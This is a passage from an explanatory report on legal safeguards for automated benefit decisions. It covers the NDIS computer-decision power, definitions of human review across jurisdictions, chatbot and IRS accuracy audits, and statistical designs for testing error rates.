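In their submission on the original bill, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) said they knew of no precedent for this power in Australian law. They argued that discretion exists to prevent unfair results in unusual cases, which a fixed tree cannot do. The department answers that unusual cases go to a person, but this works only if the tree recognises them. Suppose the tree rejects every claim that arrives more than 90 days late, and Clara's claim is that late but she was in hospital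 the whole time. The date is objective, but deciding whether her circumstances excuse the delay requires judgement. If the CEO leaves that question out of the tree, the computer will reject her claim without anyone considering her circumstances.

If the law already requires a notice, the notice must tell Clara that a computer acted, but the decision is still valid if the agency leaves this out. The decision also stands if the CEO fails to take reasonable steps to ensure that the program acts lawfully, although a court can still find it invalid for another reason. The department argues that procedural mistakes should not cast doubt on thousands of payments a day. That is a good reason to protect payments people have already received, but a weak reason to protect rejections.

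Only the CEO can use the new power to replace a computer's decision with a correct one, and the CEO cannot delegate it. Brennan and colleagues expect a bottleneck, and point out that nothing obliges the CEO to consider a request. Clara has only those rights to internal and tribunal review that she would have had if a person had made the decision. The CEO's annual report must describe the kinds of decision that the computer got wrong but need not give the number of wrong decisions, so readers may not be able to calculate an error rate.

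Other parts of the law apply lessons from Robodebt more directly. Before recovering a debt, the agency must tell Clara that the debt exists and why, and give her 28 days to respond, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). It must then explain how and why it decided to recover the money. Before suspending someone's plan for not responding, the agency must try to reach them at least five times, with three to four months between the first and last attempts. Attempts made while the person is in hospital or homeless do not count, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026).

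### Kate Chaney's safeguards bill

Australia still has no general law on how its government may automate decisions, although the Robodebt royal commission recommended in 2023 that the government consider one. The government consulted on a framework in late 2024, and the Attorney-General is now responsible for developing it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

On 7 September 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill. It would require agencies to be open about where they automate decisions, and require human oversight and override for high-risk ones, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). People would get a right to a fast review. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that the bill would also create the body that the royal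 commission proposed to monitor automated decisions.

A single standard would mean Parliament no longer had to fix systems one at a time, as it has had to do in aged care. But private members' bills seldom pass without government support, so for now Clara can't rely on this one.

### What happens when a person signs?

Rules about "solely" automated decisions have to distinguish real human decisions from token ones. For example, three officials might handle Clara's file differently after the software wrongly recommends ending her benefit.

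If an official signs an AI-drafted decision without opening the file, European and British law should treat the decision as solely automated. EU data protection authorities say that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had blocked drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said that staff had been involved, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic.

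The second official reads everything but has no power to change the result, like the delegate who sets Joan Bell's level of aged care in Australia. The ICO's draft test would class that decision as solely automated, but Australian law treats it as the delegate's own.

The third official has full authority and reads the file for 20 minutes but misses the mistake. This is a human decision under every test, so Clara loses the European and British safeguards for automated decisions, even though she lost the benefit because of a software error. Such cases are probably common. The Los Angeles caseworkers were free to reject the chatbot's wrong suggestions but seldom corrected them. The legal tests check whether a reviewer could have changed the result, but reviewers with that power may still often fail to notice when they should use it.

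Clara may not be able to tell which official she had. The GDPR makes the agency responsible for showing that it complied, so she can ask for evidence that somebody considered her case. A log of when the official opened and signed the file would help, as would figures on how often officials reject the software's recommendations. *SCHUFA* gives her a reason to ask for both, but she first has to know that software was involved.

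The NDIS law has a similar gap. An agency does not generally need the new legal authority for software that only assists an official. If the software recommends and a person decides, the agency may therefore not have to publish the decision tree or give notice that a computer acted.

A better rule would base notice and explanation on how much the software influenced the result, as Canada's directive and Article 86 of the AI Act already do. This test is less precise, and people would soon ignore warnings if they appeared on every letter for which somebody had used a spreadsheet. Agencies can manage these problems by limiting the duty to software that recommends a result or produces a score that matters to it. The right to demand human intervention can sensibly stay narrower, since Clara gains little from it if a careful person has already decided her case.

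The table shows Clara's position on 5 December 2026, assuming a federal benefit in Canada and the United States, and Level III in Canada.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | Canada | United States | Australia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice that software was used | If solely automated; for high-risk AI from December 2027 | If solely automated | Yes | Not required by the memo | NDIS notices if a computer acted; general privacy policies from 10 December |
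| Explanation | Of the logic, on request, if solely automated | Information about the decision if solely automated; ordinary reasons | With the decision, including the software's role | Ordinary reasons under Social Security law | Ordinary reasons; published decision trees for automated NDIS judgements |
| Human involvement | Depends on the law that authorises automation | On request if solely automated | A person must make the final decision | Oversight and, where appropriate, human review, unless waived | No general duty; cases outside an NDIS decision tree go to a person |
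| Appeal | Under national benefits law | Reconsideration, then First-tier Tribunal | Reconsideration, then Social Security Tribunal | Reconsideration, then administrative law judge | Internal review, then Administrative Review Tribunal |
| Who enforces the automation rules | Data protection authorities and courts | ICO and courts | Treasury Board | OMB and the agencies | OAIC for privacy; the CEO and courts for the NDIS |
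| If an official properly reviews the recommendation | Article 22 no longer applies; Article 86 would | The safeguards in Articles 22A to 22D no longer apply | The directive still applies | The memo still applies if AI was a principal basis | The privacy duty still applies if software was a key factor; the NDIS notice may not |

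## Can testing the whole system protect people better than individual hearings?

The law protects Clara mainly through safeguards in her own case: the notice she gets, the official who reads her file and the tribunal that hears her appeal. An agency could also measure how often its decisions are wrong, and change the system if the rate is too high. Ho and colleagues argue that the US Constitution already requires this when agencies adopt AI that affects people's benefits.

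### Why *Mathews* needs an error rate

Under *Mathews*, a court weighs the risk that a procedure will wrongly take away someone's benefit, and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk. An agency that has never measured its mistakes knows neither figure. Before it introduces software, it needs the error rates of its staff, of the software, and of staff who use the software. It can't calculate the third from the first two, because staff correct some of the software's mistakes and wrongly overrule some of its correct answers.

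The argument builds on work from the 1970s by Jerry Mashaw, a law professor who studied disability benefits. As Daw and colleagues summarise his view, burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's mistakes, and accuracy depends on how well the whole system performs. Ho and colleagues see the Michigan lawsuits as an example of what courts miss. Much of the federal case turned on the wording of notices, and nobody had to work out how the agency could have built a better fraud system. Clearer notices would have helped the people accused, but MiDAS would still have produced false accusations.

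This is an ambitious reading of current law. The judges in *Mathews* saw error rates but gave them little weight. Ho and colleagues accept that no existing law expressly requires agencies to compare AI with a human baseline. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) includes a statement on regularly monitoring agencies' AI, but it is not binding.

Ho and colleagues also worry that requiring agencies to test AI but not human work would encourage them to keep doing everything by hand, even where staff make more mistakes than AI. They would let agencies run small pilots before a full evaluation and put more effort into continuous checks than into one large test before launch.

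### An audit of 25 chatbots

The case for testing is strongest where no hearing will take place. In 2022 only about a quarter of unemployed Americans applied for unemployment insurance, and most of the others thought they were not eligible. If a state's chatbot wrongly gives someone that impression, she gets no notice and has no decision to appeal. American courts also seldom let people claim benefits on the ground that the government misinformed them.

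Ho and colleagues put three questions to each of the 25 state chatbots they had found. They counted an answer as helpful if it addressed the question or linked to a page that did.

| Question | Helpful answers |
| --- | --- |
| How do I file for unemployment insurance? | 14 of 25 |
| What documents do I need to file? | 8 of 25 |
| Am I eligible if I quit my job due to health issues? | 6 of 25 |

When researchers asked New Jersey's chatbot about documents, it replied that the special pandemic benefits had ended, which could make a claimant think all unemployment insurance had ended. Georgia had announced that its chatbot identified requests correctly 99% of the time, but it could not answer the documents question. New York's chatbot had won an award but could not answer any of the three questions. Texas's chatbot passed the researchers straight to a live agent. The scoring did not count that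 as a helpful answer, which was harsh because many claimants would prefer a live agent.

Five of the chatbots appeared to use generative AI, and all five answered the three questions well. The researchers then asked them 11 harder questions. Indiana's and Mississippi's chatbots got ten right, Florida's nine, Michigan's seven and South Dakota's three. Florida's chatbot correctly stated that a claimant must earn at least 1.5 times what she earned in her best quarter. It then told a claimant who had earned $7,000 in total and $3,000 in her best quarter that she had not earned enough, although she needed only $4,500.

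Eleven questions are too few for a precise score. Ten right answers out of 11 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%, and the researchers chose some questions because language models tend to get them wrong. The researchers also had no human baseline, because nobody publishes how accurate unemployment call centres are. Researchers who phoned government offices in 2021 found that fewer than 40% of their calls to unemployment agencies reached a person.

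Audits like this go out of date quickly. Indiana's chatbot misstated the earnings rule in August 2024 but stated it correctly in July 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

### The tax agency's help line

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, has measured the accuracy of its telephone advice for decades. It started the telephone service in 1974. In 1978, a small audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which works for Congress, found that about 87% of answers were correct. In 1987, GAO found that 38% were wrong or incomplete. GAO changed its questions and sampling in between, so the service had not necessarily become that much worse.

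The IRS agreed that the questions were reasonable but disputed the survey's design. GAO admitted that nobody knew what a representative set of questions would be. The IRS then built its own system of test calls in 1988, and GAO confirmed a year later that it was reliable. By 2008, 91% of answers were correct, and in 2023 the figure for tax law answers was about the same. The IRS now reviews a random sample of recorded calls, which avoids the dispute over invented questions.

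The IRS also tested software assistance early, in a 1989 pilot. The software prompted staff with questions to ask callers, and accuracy seemed to improve by 21%. GAO pointed out that the IRS had not considered whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused to pay for more until the IRS had tested it further.

This history shows that a large agency can measure the accuracy of advice from people and machines, but it doesn't prove that measuring caused the improvement. Accuracy was also only part of the service. Around the time the error rate reached 9%, the IRS was planning for nearly three in ten callers not to get through.

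### What a test of decisions would involve

A tax question usually has a correct answer that an auditor can look up. A decision on a claim like Denise's is harder to mark, but an agency could do it in these steps:

1. Draw decided cases at random, taking denials and grants separately.
2. Hide the result, the software's score and the first official's reasons.
3. Have two experienced adjudicators decide each case independently, and a third settle any disagreement.
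4. Contact the claimant and employer in some cases, to find out whether the file left out anything important.
5. Count wrongful denials and wrongful grants separately.
6. Run the same cases through the alternatives, such as staff alone and software alone.
7. Stop or limit the system if mistakes exceed a level that the agency fixed in advance.

The experts must apply the law itself, not the software's version of it. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argues that programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code. A tester who checked only that the software followed its instructions would have passed Robodebt, which averaged incomes as intended. The experts should also contact the people affected, because an expert who rereads a file that lacks Denise's text message will probably repeat the original mistake.

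Nevada's target for its drafting tool is a single success rate, which can hide which people the mistakes affect.

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims granted | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Granted by mistake | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Claims denied | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Denied by mistake | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Overall error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of denials that were wrong | 10% | 40% |

System B turns away four times as many eligible people as System A. System A costs the government more and can hurt claimants if the agency later demands the money back.

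### How many cases are enough?

The sample size depends on how precise the agency wants to be. The usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

where n is the number of cases, p is the expected error rate, e is the margin of error and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. For an error rate near 10% and a margin of three percentage points, this gives 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.03², or about 384 cases. If the experts find 38 mistakes, the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. The size of the programme hardly matters, so an agency with a million decisions needs about as many cases as one with 20,000. If each of two experts spends an hour on every case, the test takes 768 hours, or nearly five months of one person's time.

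Comparing two methods requires larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 7%, the agency would need about 1,350 cases for each method, or fewer if it tests both methods on the same cases.

The quarterly federal audits of unemployment decisions are much smaller. They review at most 100 cases from a state, and even at that size the margin of error is more than eight points either way when the pass rate is near 75%. A state could therefore meet the standard in one quarter and miss it in the next without any real change in its work.

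### People the sample misses

Suppose 5% of claimants left work to look after a relative, as Denise did. A random sample of 384 cases would include only about 19 of them. If the system gets 20% of their cases wrong, twice the general rate, there is about a one-in-four chance that the sample will contain two or fewer of those mistakes. An agency would expect about two at the general rate, so it would see no sign of a problem.

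It could instead deliberately sample 384 cases from this group and give them less weight when calculating the overall rate. A purely random sample would need about 7,700 cases to include that many from the group.

This works only for groups that the agency knows about and records. If one claimant in 1,000 has an unusual combination of circumstances, a sample of 384 has a 68% chance of including nobody like that. In an agency with 100,000 claims a year, the software could get all 100 of these people's cases wrong and add only a tenth of a percentage point to its error rate.

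Agencies can look for failures by running invented cases through the software. Legal aid lawyers could write claims for people who worked in two states, were paid late or had no fixed address, and see how the software handles them. These tests will still miss circumstances that nobody thought of. An appeal can reveal those circumstances because the claimant only has to say what happened, and doesn't need to know that her case is unusual.

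### A rule for stopping

Measuring an error rate protects people only if someone has to act on the result. In American food assistance, the federal government makes states with high payment error rates share the cost, but it does not penalise persistently high rates of improper denials. Those denial rates rose sharply between 2019 and 2023, even though the government was measuring them.

Unemployment agencies that miss federal standards must file a corrective action plan. States filed 874 such plans in 2022, and many of Washington State's were only a few sentences long. The only stronger sanction is to withhold all of a state's administrative funding, which the government appears never to have done.

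A halting rule should therefore set the response in advance. For example, an agency could check 100 automated denials a month and stop issuing them if ten or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 5%, this rule would stop the system unnecessarily in about 3% of months. If the rate has risen to 15%, the rule would have about a 94% chance of stopping the system in any given month. A limit below ten would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms.

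Stopping the software entirely could leave eligible people waiting for money, so it could keep approving claims while staff take over the denials. The agency should also review the cases it has already decided. Ho and colleagues cite a federal memo on buying AI that encourages agencies to make vendors restore the previous version if an update performs badly.

### When the experts disagree

All these figures assume that the experts know the right answer. Suppose they are wrong in 10% of yes-or-no cases. If the software is also wrong in 10%, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, its measured error rate will be 18%. But if the software learned from the same experts' past decisions and makes exactly the same mistakes, its measured error rate will be zero.

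Adjudicators can disagree without either making a mistake. One may think that Denise should have asked for leave before she quit, and another that her mother's condition left no time for it. A court might uphold either decision. The agency should therefore publish how often the two experts disagreed before the third stepped in, and count those cases separately from clear errors. If experts disagree about 15% of a certain kind of claim, calling software 98% accurate on such claims means little. Talking to the claimant is also most likely to matter in the claims that experts disagree about.

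### Better hearings, better machines or better audits

Citron worried that automation had made hearings less useful, because claimants received poor notice and hearing officers tended to presume that the computer was right. Citron also thought the *Mathews* test is poorly suited to weighing the cost of finding out how software reached its results. Suppose an expert charges $50,000 to find a fault that cost each claimant $2,000. The fee far exceeds one claimant's loss, but it is small compared with the $2 million lost if the fault affected 1,000 people. Citron proposed better notice, redesigned hearings and quality control, in which officials investigate the system without waiting for claimants to challenge it. Quality control would replace only part of the older procedure.

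Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. He argued in 2020 that the limits on machine decisions should come from what the technology cannot do well, and that a right to a well-calibrated machine would usually serve people better. The Los Angeles results support part of his argument, since caseworkers there had the final say and still let most of the chatbot's mistakes through. But being heard is different from having a human decide. Denise needs some way to explain that she told Rob about her mother, whether a person or a machine then makes the decision.

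In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) suggests centralising adjudication in one or a few AI systems. When an appeal corrects one of thousands of human adjudicators, the others carry on as before, and even that adjudicator may not change much. A court-ordered change to a shared system, by contrast, applies to every later case. Agencies would keep a dossier on each system covering its purpose, data, error rates for different groups, known weaknesses and updates. If an agency had audited the system properly and independent auditors had confirmed this, courts would presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable.

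A shared system spreads mistakes as efficiently as corrections. Robodebt, for example, repeated the same error across many cases by using one formula. The case for testing the whole system is strongest where the criteria are clear and officials have little discretion. Caputo describes most adjudication as simple classification, which fits checking Denise's earnings much better than deciding whether to believe her or her employer.

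The presumption is riskier for claimants. Under Caputo's rule, a claimant would have to find a specific flaw in the software, such as a bias that the audit missed, and not just say that it is untrustworthy. Someone without a lawyer is unlikely to manage that. A good audit should count in the agency's favour when someone challenges the whole system, but it isn't evidence of what Denise told her manager.

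### What an average can't give

Suppose better software cuts wrongful denials from 12,000 a year to 8,000. That is 4,000 fewer, which may be more than appeals could correct. But the 8,000 people still wrongly denied need a way to get their money, and some of them would have been paid under the old system.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that accuracy alone does not give a system authority, and that people also want to recognise who made the rules, get reasons they can follow and have a credible review of the decision. Where an agency can't explain each result, Abiri would accept published principles about what the system does, short letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and a predictable way to seek review. These claims are about what makes people accept power, and the public could accept an unfair system or reject a fair one. Still, a claimant who has lost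 her income has good reason to want an answer about her own case.

Calo and Citron similarly argue in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that the case for giving agencies power rests on their expertise and flexibility, and that agencies weaken this case if they hand their judgement to software that has neither. Calo and Citron would let agencies adopt a tool only if it strengthens that case.

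Ho and colleagues agree that accuracy is not enough, and they want agencies to use surveys and focus groups to measure dignity and trust too. A survey might find that most claimants felt respected. That is useful to know, but it doesn't help a claimant nobody listened to.

### Deciding where to hold hearings

Testing is a poor replacement for hearings but a good way to decide where they are most needed. Even Ho and colleagues would leave complex cases and appeals to civil servants.

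Suppose an agency runs a test on the claims its software proposes to deny. It phones a random selection of those claimants before the decision, then has experts check the results.

| Reason for the proposed denial | Wrongly denied without a call | Wrongly denied after a call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earnings too low | 2% | 1% |
| Document missing | 15% | 5% |
| Left work without good cause | 30% | 12% |

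A hundred calls would prevent one wrongful denial in the first group, ten in the second and 18 in the third. These figures measure the probable value of an additional safeguard under *Mathews*. If the agency has time for only some of the calls, it should start with people like Denise, whom it is about to deny for leaving work. People with low earnings should still get a hearing if they ask, because 2% of a large group is a lot of people.

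Whether someone gets a hearing should depend on how much she could lose as well as on how often the system makes mistakes. Someone accused of fraud, or about to lose her only income, should be heard before the agency acts, even if mistakes are rare.

Hearings can also improve the tests. If three claimants win because payroll data put a late bonus in the wrong quarter, the agency should include more claims with late bonuses in its next sample.
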